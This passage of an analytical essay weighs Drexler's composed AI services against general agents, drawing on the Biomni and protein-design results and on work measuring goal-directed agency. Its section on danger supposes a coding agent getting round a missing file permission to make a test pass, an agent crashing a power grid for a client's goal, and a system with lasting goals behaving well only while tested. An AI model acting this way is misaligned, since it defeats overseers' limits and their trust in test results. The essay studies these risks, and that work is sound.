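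A researcher gave Biomni 458 files of glucose and temperature readings from 30 people and asked it to look for meaningful patterns in how the body produces heat. Biomni inferred mealtimes from the glucose readings and compared temperatures before and after. According to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), this took 40 minutes, and the Biomni paper's senior author, Jure Leskovec, estimated that a person would have needed 60 hours or more. Biomni reported that temperature rose after meals by 2.19 °C on average, with a median of 1.10 °C and a maximum of 15.56 °C. Body temperature can't rise by 15 °C after a meal. The largest values presumably came from a loose sensor or a changing room temperature, and they pulled up the average, but the paper presents the result as a consistent response to eating. Each program may have worked correctly, but the system still needed somebody to notice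 that the answer was impossible, and that check takes up part of the time the system saves.

By July 2026, when *Science* published a version of the study, more than 10,000 laboratories were using the prototype, according to Stanford University. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged that it still struggled with clinical judgement, new kinds of experimental reasoning and deep synthesis.

### How much the parts add

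Biomni's headline result comes from eight further tasks, including diagnosing rare diseases, finding the gene behind a trait and matching old drugs to new uses. Biomni beat a bare language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by an average of 402%. Its lead was 43% over the coding agent and 20% over a version of itself that chained its actions in the style of ReAct instead of writing programs. These are relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 20% correct counts as a 100% gain.

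Averages of relative gains can mislead when some scores start near zero. The paper's chart gives a number for each task, so readers can calculate the medians.

| Biomni compared with | Average gain | Median gain | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare language model | 402% | 108% | 1.3% | Infinite (the bare model scored zero) |
| Coding agent | 43% | 19% | 3.6% | 180% |
| Biomni with ReAct-style chaining | 20% | 8% | 0.2% | 94% |

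The 402% figure excludes the task on which the bare model scored zero, and about three quarters of it comes from a single task on which Biomni scored 21 times as high as the bare model. The typical gain over the coding agent, 19%, seems a better measure of how much a large collection of specialised parts adds, since most users of a language model can already let it write and run code.

The chart also shows that tools can lower performance. The coding agent scored between 2% and 9% below the bare model on three of the eight tasks. On one of those three, the version of Biomni with ReAct-style chaining also scored below the bare model, by about 11%, even though it had Biomni's tools. Adding parts helped most where the model lacked information or a method. On other tasks, the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

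None of these results compare systems using equal amounts of computation. Biomni averaged between 6 and 24 steps per run, depending on the task, while the model alone answered from what it already knew. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra computation, which a single model could also have used to reason for longer or try several times. Claude 3.7 is also several generations old. A current model would need less help but would also use the tools better, so the gap in late 2026 could be smaller or larger.

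### Protein design by a language model and its tools

A result from August 2026 depends less on benchmark questions. Anthropic had two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Binders are useful in research and occasionally as drugs. To make one, a designer chooses a patch on the target, generates a shape that could fit against it, finds an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape, predicts how the sequence will fold, and ranks the candidates. Small specialised models exist for most of these steps.

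The models installed and ran the specialised programs themselves, in campaigns of 24 to 48 hours, and nobody intervened in the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made every protein exactly as the models specified. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and the models produced at least one successful design for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Of the designs the models ranked first, 49% bound.

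One of the laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, also runs design competitions for people. It found that Claude's hit rates exceeded those of all its competitions when counting only newly designed small binders. However, pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that the model had access to the human entries in four of six contests, although it was instructed not to start from existing binders.

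In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, the biotechnology writer Joe Horsman (2026) objected to headlines that credited the language model alone. He argued that Claude had coordinated RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN, ESMFold and other specialised models that protein designers use every day, and had not learned protein physics itself. Claude also worked from a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained how to run a campaign, including when to use each tool, how the tools fail and which scores to trust. The run against many targets was not cheap, since it took 12,500 hours of computation on H100 processors.

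The prompt matters for the argument about specialisation because somebody had written a specialist's working knowledge into it, and a general model used that knowledge without further training. Drexler had described this kind of adaptation by prompt in 2023.

### The arithmetic of specialisation

Drexler (2025) argues in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that economics favours composed systems. Training a model takes computation roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The most efficient D grows in proportion to N, so the computation grows roughly with N².

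For the price of training one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, the smaller models would hold 10 or 100 times as many parameters, which Drexler treats as information capacity. Running a model costs roughly in proportion to its parameter count, so the smaller models would also produce 10 or 100 times as much output per dollar.

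The table also shows how much data each option would need, assuming the common rule of thumb that 20 tokens per parameter is the efficient amount.

| | One model of 500 billion | 100 models of 50 billion | 10,000 models of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameters in total | 0.5 trillion | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Data per model | 10 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
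| Data in total | 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |
| Computation per token of output | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |

The total amount of data grows by the same factor as the total capacity. If the specialists are to know different things, together they need ten or a hundred times as much distinct data as the large model. Hospitals and laboratories do hold large collections that no general model has seen, but few fields have 100 billion tokens of their own. If the specialists instead share most of their data, much of their training repeats the same material.

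Some of that repetition is unavoidable, because specialists have skills in common. A cardiology model that reads papers needs English, statistics and some ability to reason. Drexler describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles with ever more specialised layers around it, and his argument works only if the core is small enough to copy. Suppose that the core takes up 40 of the 50 billion parameters in each medium-sized model. The hundred models then hold 40 billion parameters' worth of shared knowledge and 100 × 10 billion of specialised knowledge, about twice the capacity of the single large model instead of ten times. If the core takes up 45 billion, the advantage nearly disappears, and models with only 5 billion parameters cannot contain the core at all. (The sizes are invented. Nobody knows how large the core is, or whether knowledge divides so neatly.)

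Drexler's examples of small models that perform very well come mostly from vision, speech recognition and robotic control, where a model may not need much of that core. He also mentions a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters and a general reasoning model with 8 billion. For work that depends on language, developers have usually fine-tuned a model that already contains the core, as Barnett described, and Drexler accepts that this avoids some of the costs.

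A mixture-of-experts design offers a middle way within a single model, since each token passes through only some of the network's parts. Drexler notes that this cuts computation by a constant factor but does not change how computation grows with model size. That's correct, but a tenfold cut would match the whole saving in running costs he expects from the 50-billion-parameter specialists.

He acknowledged that specialists had achieved little by 2025 and attributed this to the human work they require. Someone has to recognise where a specialist would help, collect the data and judge the results, and the people who can do this are in hospitals and universities, not AI companies. Someone also has to choose a specialist for each job and carry the context from one to the next. Companies scaled up general models instead because, he wrote, "capital proves cheaper than time, knowledge, and human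 coordination". He expected AI to take over much of this organising work, and the binder campaigns partly support him, since Claude managed a set of difficult programs that normally require an expert.

Coordination is also a computational problem, because an orchestrator's mistakes accumulate over a task. If it handles each step correctly 98% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it completes 89% of six-step tasks and 62% of 24-step tasks. These figures are pessimistic, since Biomni did recover from some errors, for example by debugging its own programs. But they show why improving the orchestrator can help more than adding another hundred tools.

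### Choosing a model for each question

Routers allow a more controlled comparison, because the same benchmark can record both quality and price. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a market of many models in which "judges" evaluate what each model does well and a router sends each question to a suitable one. Several of these researchers work at Martian, a company that builds routers.

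A router can beat every model it draws on when the models make different mistakes. If model A answers 80% of questions correctly, model B answers 75%, and both get only 10% wrong, a perfect router would score 90%. If A gets every question right that B does, routing cannot score higher than A alone, though it might still save money.

The studies that Quirke and colleagues collect suggest that real routers capture some of this gain. CARROT is a router that predicts from the question alone how well each model will answer and how much it will cost. On the RouterBench benchmark, it scored higher than any single model across the range of prices. Another approach is a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if a judge rejects the answer. FrugalGPT, an early cascade, cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. The RouterBench study found that a cascade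 beat single models at several price levels on three public benchmarks, but the result depended heavily on how good the judge was.

Simple arithmetic shows when a cascade loses. Let the cheap model cost c per question, the judge j and the expensive model C, and let p be the share of questions that the judge passes on. The cascade costs c + j + pC on average, which is less than C only if

p < 1 − (c + j)/C.

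If the cheap model and the judge together cost 15% as much as the expensive model, the cascade stops saving money once it sends more than 85% of the questions to the expensive model. It works well when many of the requests are easy. Research problems nearly always need the strongest model, so a user with only hard questions would do better to send them straight to it.

This is the best evidence in the section for composition at equal cost, but it supports only part of Drexler's case. These routers chose mostly among general models of different sizes and prices, and none of the studies tested thousands of specialists trained on separate fields. Quirke and colleagues make the wider claim that specialised systems consistently beat generalists where the stakes are high or the work needs a lot of knowledge. They support this with Adam Smith on the division of labour, Hayek on dispersed knowledge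 and Condorcet's theorem about juries. Condorcet showed that if voters are each right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. They accept that many specialists will derive from foundation models, so the specialists' errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Must a specialist win?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more theoretical case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. An algorithm does well because its assumptions suit its task. They add that the more tasks a system with fixed resources covers, the less it has for each, and that training on several tasks at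 once can cause negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity and performance on each gets worse. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made major progress in predicting protein structures because its developers designed it for that problem. They consider it highly unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will beat a specialist at either task.

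The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it covers all possible problems, most of which are meaningless noise, while the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that joint training helps when tasks share an underlying structure. Only experiments can settle whether proteins and laundry, or proteins and English, share enough of it. They also make an exception for general systems that develop specialised parts internally, and count mixture-of-experts models as an example. Given that exception, a general model outperforming specialised ones would hardly count against their view, but it would still count against Drexler's, because specialised parts hidden in a single network give outsiders no interface to inspect.

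The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued the opposite in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He thought deep learning had shown that training one system on a whole task works better than assembling one from parts, if the whole task can be learned. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected modular services to come first for any given task, because they need less computation, and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computation, data and model capacity grew.

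This happens because people decide what each part of a structured system passes to the next. If a vision program passes on only a list of edges, later stages can't use whatever the list leaves out. End-to-end training uses errors in the final result to adjust every stage, so the network can learn what to pass on. But it needs many examples of the whole task and a way to score them.

Drexler replied in correspondence that integrated agents only seem more efficient, because people cannot see the mechanism inside a single system and so imagine that it is simpler. This is a fair warning about how people think, but it does not explain the results in vision and language, where integrated systems measurably outperformed composed ones. Shah treated the question of structure as separate from whether an integrated system would have long-term goals.

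Goldfeder and colleagues give a better answer to the evidence from vision and language when they discuss the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They agree with Sutton that developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but they think the system will still benefit from specializing in proteins. AlphaFold is an example, since it specializes in proteins and its developers trained it end to end. On this view, end-to-end training weakens the case for dividing one task among separately trained components, but not the case for using separate systems for different tasks.

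### GPT-6 designs a protein

A result from OpenAI counts against that view. In November 2026 the company announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) describes one example in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). To design a binder for a receptor, the model first suggested how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction.

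OpenAI tested binders from GPT-6.2 against five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the binders' shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for the laboratory. So GPT-6.2 replaced the specialised model at one stage of a campaign like Claude's.

| | Claude (August 2026) | GPT-6.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the binder | Specialised models, run by Claude | The language model, using code |
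| Amino-acid sequence | Specialised models, run by Claude | Specialised models |
| Selection | Claude, with help from structure predictors | Specialised models |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| Targets with at least one binder | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

The two hit rates do not show which method is better, because the targets and the laboratories differed and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. For the same reasons, neither rate can be reliably compared with the 19% that RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing shapes, achieved in its original paper. A proper test would keep the targets, the sequence model, the selection and the budget the same, and change only the system that designs the shapes.

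MotifBench, a computational benchmark in which a system has to build a protein around a given structural feature, comes closer to that. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but a newer internal OpenAI model produced satisfactory designs 43.7% of the time, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, as 凤凰网 reports. Shah predicted this, and it goes against the expectation that a generalist will lose to a specialist in the specialist's own field. However, RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and Claude's campaign already used a successor, so the general model has not necessarily overtaken the best specialist. A high score in a computer test is also weak evidence of how many of the proteins will bind in a laboratory.

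In a second round of experiments, the model rewrote the sequences of the binding loops in six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their targets. It also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 still bound their targets. Starting from a protein that already works is much easier than inventing one, which probably explains most of the difference between these rates and the 11%.

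Even if general models come to match the specialists at every stage, cost may keep the specialists in use. A campaign generates and discards large numbers of candidates. A small model can produce these more cheaply than a large one, which has to reason and write code, so an orchestrator that could do the work itself might still delegate it. Drexler's point about running costs would then hold even though his point about capacity had failed.

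How soon a general model replaces a part also depends on what kind of part it is. A larger model can learn to do what a structure predictor does. A database holds many obscure or recent facts that a model may not have learned, and Biomni's clearest advantage over the coding agent was on questions about databases. An instrument produces facts that nobody has yet. GPT-6.2 did part of the work of RFdiffusion, but OpenAI still had to send the 322 designs to a laboratory to find out that 35 of them bound.

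## What counts as goal-directed agency, and can it be measured?

In the protein campaigns of August 2026, Claude ran other programs for up to two days without anyone intervening in its design decisions. Most AI companies would call it an agent for that reason. Drexler would not have objected to this, because his concern was agents with open-ended goals. Whether capable systems can avoid agency therefore depends on which definition of agency we use.

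### Four things that "agent" can mean

The confusion over the word "agent" is old. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in AI back to a 1973 paper on programs that play a role "according to a script". By 1995 two researchers were warning that "agent" might become a "noise term". Companies still disagree about what counts as an agent. Anthropic requires a model that directs its own process and use of tools, while the software firm LangChain requires only a model that decides the control flow of an application. The chemist's router, which picks one tool and stops, would presumably be an agent for LangChain but not for Anthropic.

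Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives through several steps of planning, and keep track of the state of its surroundings. Systems that meet these requirements differ by degree on five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to learn. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on four dimensions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarizes these as autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the environment directly), goal complexity and generality.

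Both schemes are useful for describing products, but neither separates systems that pursue goals they are given from systems that form their own. This distinction matters a great deal for safety because the two kinds of system raise different concerns. Bent accepts goals that somebody else specifies as well as goals that arise inside the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a system as more capable if it can "form or pursue" more complex goals.

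It helps to separate four properties. A system can act on the world, changing something without a person carrying out its outputs. It can work without supervision. It can adapt its behaviour to reach an outcome, trying another way when the first fails. And it can have goals of its own that persist between tasks and that a user's instructions neither set nor remove. Four familiar systems combine these properties differently.

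| | Acts on the world | Works without supervision | Adapts to reach an outcome | Has lasting goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it switches the heating | Yes, for years | Barely; it has one fixed response to the temperature | No; the owner sets the temperature |
| Route planner | No; the driver does the driving | No; the driver can ignore any suggestion | Yes, in its calculation; it finds another route if a road closes | No; the destination lasts for one trip |
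| Coding agent | Yes, it edits files and runs commands | For hours at a time | Yes; if a test fails, it tries another repair | Not by design; the user supplies the task |
| Company | Yes, through its staff and machines | Mostly, within the law | Yes; it changes its prices when its customers change | Yes; it seeks profit whoever works there |

The systems in this table cannot be ranked on a single scale from "tool" to "agent". The thermostat acts on the world without supervision and the route planner does not, but the route planner is much better at finding new ways to reach an outcome. The coding agent's last entry is also less certain than it looks, because training may give a model tendencies that nobody designed.

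### Why a utility function proves so little

An older approach in AI safety defined an agent as something that maximises a utility function. Karnofsky granted that one could fit such a function to Google Maps, and Shah later showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* how to fit one to any behaviour.

Finding a utility function that a system maximises perfectly does not show that the system is trying to maximise it. Such a function can be written for any system whose entire policy, the rule that gives its action a after every possible history h, is known. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 if it would not. The system scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. For a stopped clock, this function gives a point for each minute the clock stands still. The clock gets every point, yet it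 does nothing to prevent anybody from repairing it. A clever machine that was trying to collect such points might give up a few of them to prevent a repair that would lose it many more.

Utility functions mattered because of coherence arguments. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink it prefers. After three swaps, it has the drink it started with and is three pence poorer. A very intelligent machine would presumably avoid such losses. Many writers concluded that it must therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility, and that it would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

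Shah rejects the last step. If every possible system maximises some utility function, then maximising one cannot show that a machine is goal-directed, let alone dangerous. He separates this from the argument that people are likely to build goal-directed systems on purpose, which his objection does not address.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks an earlier step. As Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains, the result that people usually cite is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. It states that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

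- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

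The theorem contains nothing about agents losing money, so showing that a violation loses an agent money requires a separate argument like the one about drinks. Such arguments rest on their own assumptions. Thornley finds that the other results people cite don't show this either. Some constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, and one that does concern inferior strategies assumes completeness and transitivity.

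Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Somebody might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. People with such gaps can avoid being exploited if they never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Without this policy, they might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. With it, they will refuse the second trade and keep the album, because they have already turned down the egg with the dollar.

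Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. A machine could therefore be very intelligent and impossible to exploit in this way without being an expected-utility maximiser.

Shah's claim that everything maximises a utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some capable agents do not, because they mean different kinds of function. Shah's can reward a system's actions for their own sake, so some such function fits any behaviour, and this makes it useless for predicting what the system will do. Thornley is concerned with preferences about outcomes, such as who ends up with the egg. A function restricted to outcomes can be used to make predictions, but nobody has proved that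 a capable system must have one.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that there is still pressure towards such behaviour. This claim is weaker than a theorem and easier to believe. For example, if a developer rewards a system for final results, training will penalise it for repeatedly returning to where it started. But in that case the system pursues outcomes because of the reward the developer chose, and the coherence axioms add little to the explanation.

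### Would it behave differently if its actions had different effects?

Shah's construction works because it describes what a system does without asking what the behaviour is for, a question that experiments can address. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

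The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, its chance is 30%. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. Either change makes left the better choice. If the mouse learns of the change and switches to left, its behaviour depends on where its choice would take it.

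A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter changes the setup so that whether the mouse gets the cheese no longer depends on its position, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that combines many such experiments into a diagram of which decisions each agent makes and which outcomes it pursues. They prove that the diagram is correct under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter each mechanism in the system. Real experiments will rarely meet these conditions, but the basic test is still useful.

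By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for a system trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it has stopped learning.

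Language models also have fixed weights after training, but the scaffold adds each new result to the model's input, and a person can describe a change in plain English. If a developer tells a coding agent that the usual save command now deletes files, the agent will presumably use another one. A fixed workflow would keep calling the old command until somebody rewrote it. So an agent loop can pass the test during a single task without any change to the weights. This weakens Drexler's point that a system which has finished learning is the same system that the testers examined, because the same weights can produce new behaviour in circumstances the testers never set up.

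### A score in bits

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure with degrees. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two forecasts of what a system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other assumes that it is pursuing a utility function U with some level of skill, and assumes as little else as possible. The score is the amount by which the second forecast beats the first:

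MEG(π, U) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The sum covers each decision D, where n is the number of options and s is what the system can observe at that point. Each m is a hypothetical policy for pursuing U. There is one m for each possible level of success, and it is the most random policy that achieves that level. The maximum picks the m that best predicts the real system.

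Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and makes one decision, to go left or right. It goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best m gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct direction and 0.1 to the wrong one, so its average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. The random forecast scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 whichever way the mouse goes. The difference is 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80% case with natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is 0.28 bits.

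| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The last row is included because a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. The score also grows with the number of decisions, so ten independent choices like the one above give 5.3 bits. The score is best understood as how much evidence there is that the behaviour is not accidental, and it fairly compares only systems that face the same decisions.

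MEG avoids Shah's problem if its user defines the utility function only over the effects of the system's actions. Otherwise any system with perfectly predictable behaviour gets the maximum score, whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore tell us little. For a composed system, one would instead score its effects on files, databases or bank balances.

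The thermostat should get the maximum MEG score, because the hypothesis that it aims at 20 °C predicts all its switching decisions, but Kenton and colleagues do not consider it an agent. MEG measures behaviour only under the conditions in which it was observed, whereas the causal test changes those conditions. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour when circumstances change.

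They also proved a theorem about instrumental goals. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. For example, a system that collects money in order to do something else will appear to have money as its goal while it is collecting it. This helps anyone watching for danger, because they can notice the pursuit of resources without guessing the final goal. But it also means they cannot tell from the score whether the system would stop once it had enough.

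Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples rely on odd cases, such as a mouse in a maze with no cheese, which MEG handles by scoring any goal the system cannot affect as zero. Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A tennis player might be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three.

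The problem appears in MacDermott and colleagues' experiment. They put a program in a small grid and rewarded it for reaching any square in a goal region. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the program's score for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained its behaviour, the score remained high. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour well.

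Rajcic and Søgaard add that real systems interact with people and other machines, and that modelling how they all respond to one another quickly requires too much computation. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems correct, but the scores can still be useful. An investigator can test whether a goal involving its account balance explains a trading system's behaviour better than chance does, provided they name the balance in advance.

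### Do language models try their hardest?

A low score can have two causes, because a system may make no effort to reach an outcome or may simply be bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. (Shah is one of the authors.) They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

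GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is what random choices would achieve, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, that full use of the model's skills would produce one of 17.5, and that the model builds one of 17. Its score is 2/2.5, or 0.8. (These heights are invented.) A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best.

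R* is hard to find, so Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and simulated what it would achieve if it did each part as well within the whole task as it did alone. All the tasks involved a few simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the first, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The third also required it to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of these challenges.

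A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The shortfall was clearest in measuring, where every model measured each block fewer times when this was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers.

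Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves, so forgetfulness in a long conversation does not explain most of why models fell short of their potential. Lack of skill does not explain it either, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models once they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but it stayed well below its potential even when encouraged.

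The scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because all these models are now several generations old and the researchers left out reasoning models, which they found often invented the environment's replies. The method also measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt, and testing newer models would not change that. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with careful measurement. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be weakly goal-directed, or it may be effectively pursuing a different goal, such as brevity.

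*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, could find its way through grids with walls. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

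The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, because the researchers changed what an action achieves and watched whether the behaviour changed too, which it mostly did. The remaining tendency to move towards the key looks more like a habit learned from human text, in which keys usually matter, than like a plan.

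Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read specific information from a network's internal activity. They used the probes to recover a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and parts of a plan several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that look aimless may therefore be reasonable given an inaccurate map, but a purely behavioural score would count them against the model. However, the researchers already knew what to look for. Finding the position of a goal square in a grid is much easier than finding a goal that nobody has thought of.

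### Which sense matters for danger?

The argument about instrumental goals depends mainly on the ability to adapt behaviour to reach an outcome. Suppose a coding agent has to make a test pass but lacks permission to change the relevant file. It can run commands, which gives it the means to get round the restriction, and nobody is watching, which gives it the opportunity. But it will look for a way round only if it searches for whatever makes the test pass. A thermostat also acts for years without supervision, but if somebody unplugs the heater, it keeps sending the same signal.

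A system can do great harm on somebody else's behalf, without lasting goals of its own. Drexler's money-maximiser gets its goal from a client, and it could still crash a power grid to win a bet. How much harm such a system can do depends on how widely it searches for ways to reach the outcome and whether the outcome has any natural limit. Lasting goals would add a different danger, because a user could not remove them by ending the task or changing the instructions. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with such goals might also behave well in a test because that served its purposes.

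Drexler's proposal allows adaptation within a task and relies on limits to the task. It needs some adaptation so that an agent loop can respond when the chemist's compound turns out to decompose. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles call for partial goal-directedness; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Likewise, a good coding agent should try a second repair when the first one fails, but stop when it needs a permission it does not have. These measures can distinguish that agent from one that treats the missing permission as another obstacle only if the test includes a forbidden route.

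## Can a set of bounded services become an agent as a whole?

In 2019 Drexler noted that people discussing AI safety widely assumed that a collection of sufficiently capable services would act as a single agent. He called the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak", but also described ways it could come true.

### Rational parts without a rational whole

Drexler grants that each service may be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, a weak requirement, since even a system that never acts satisfies it. But a group of rational agents need not have a utility function, and there is no standard way to combine its members' utility functions into one.

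Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also found the best-known example. Suppose three services help a chemist choose among solvents A, B and C.

| Service | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by price | A | B | C |
| Ranks by safety | B | C | A |
| Ranks by dissolving power | C | A | B |

The price and dissolving services rank A above B, the price and safety services rank B above C, and the safety and dissolving services rank C above A. A utility function for the majority would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which no three numbers satisfy. If the services vote on one swap at a time, they will lose money just like the agent with circular tastes in drinks, even though each service's own ranking is consistent.

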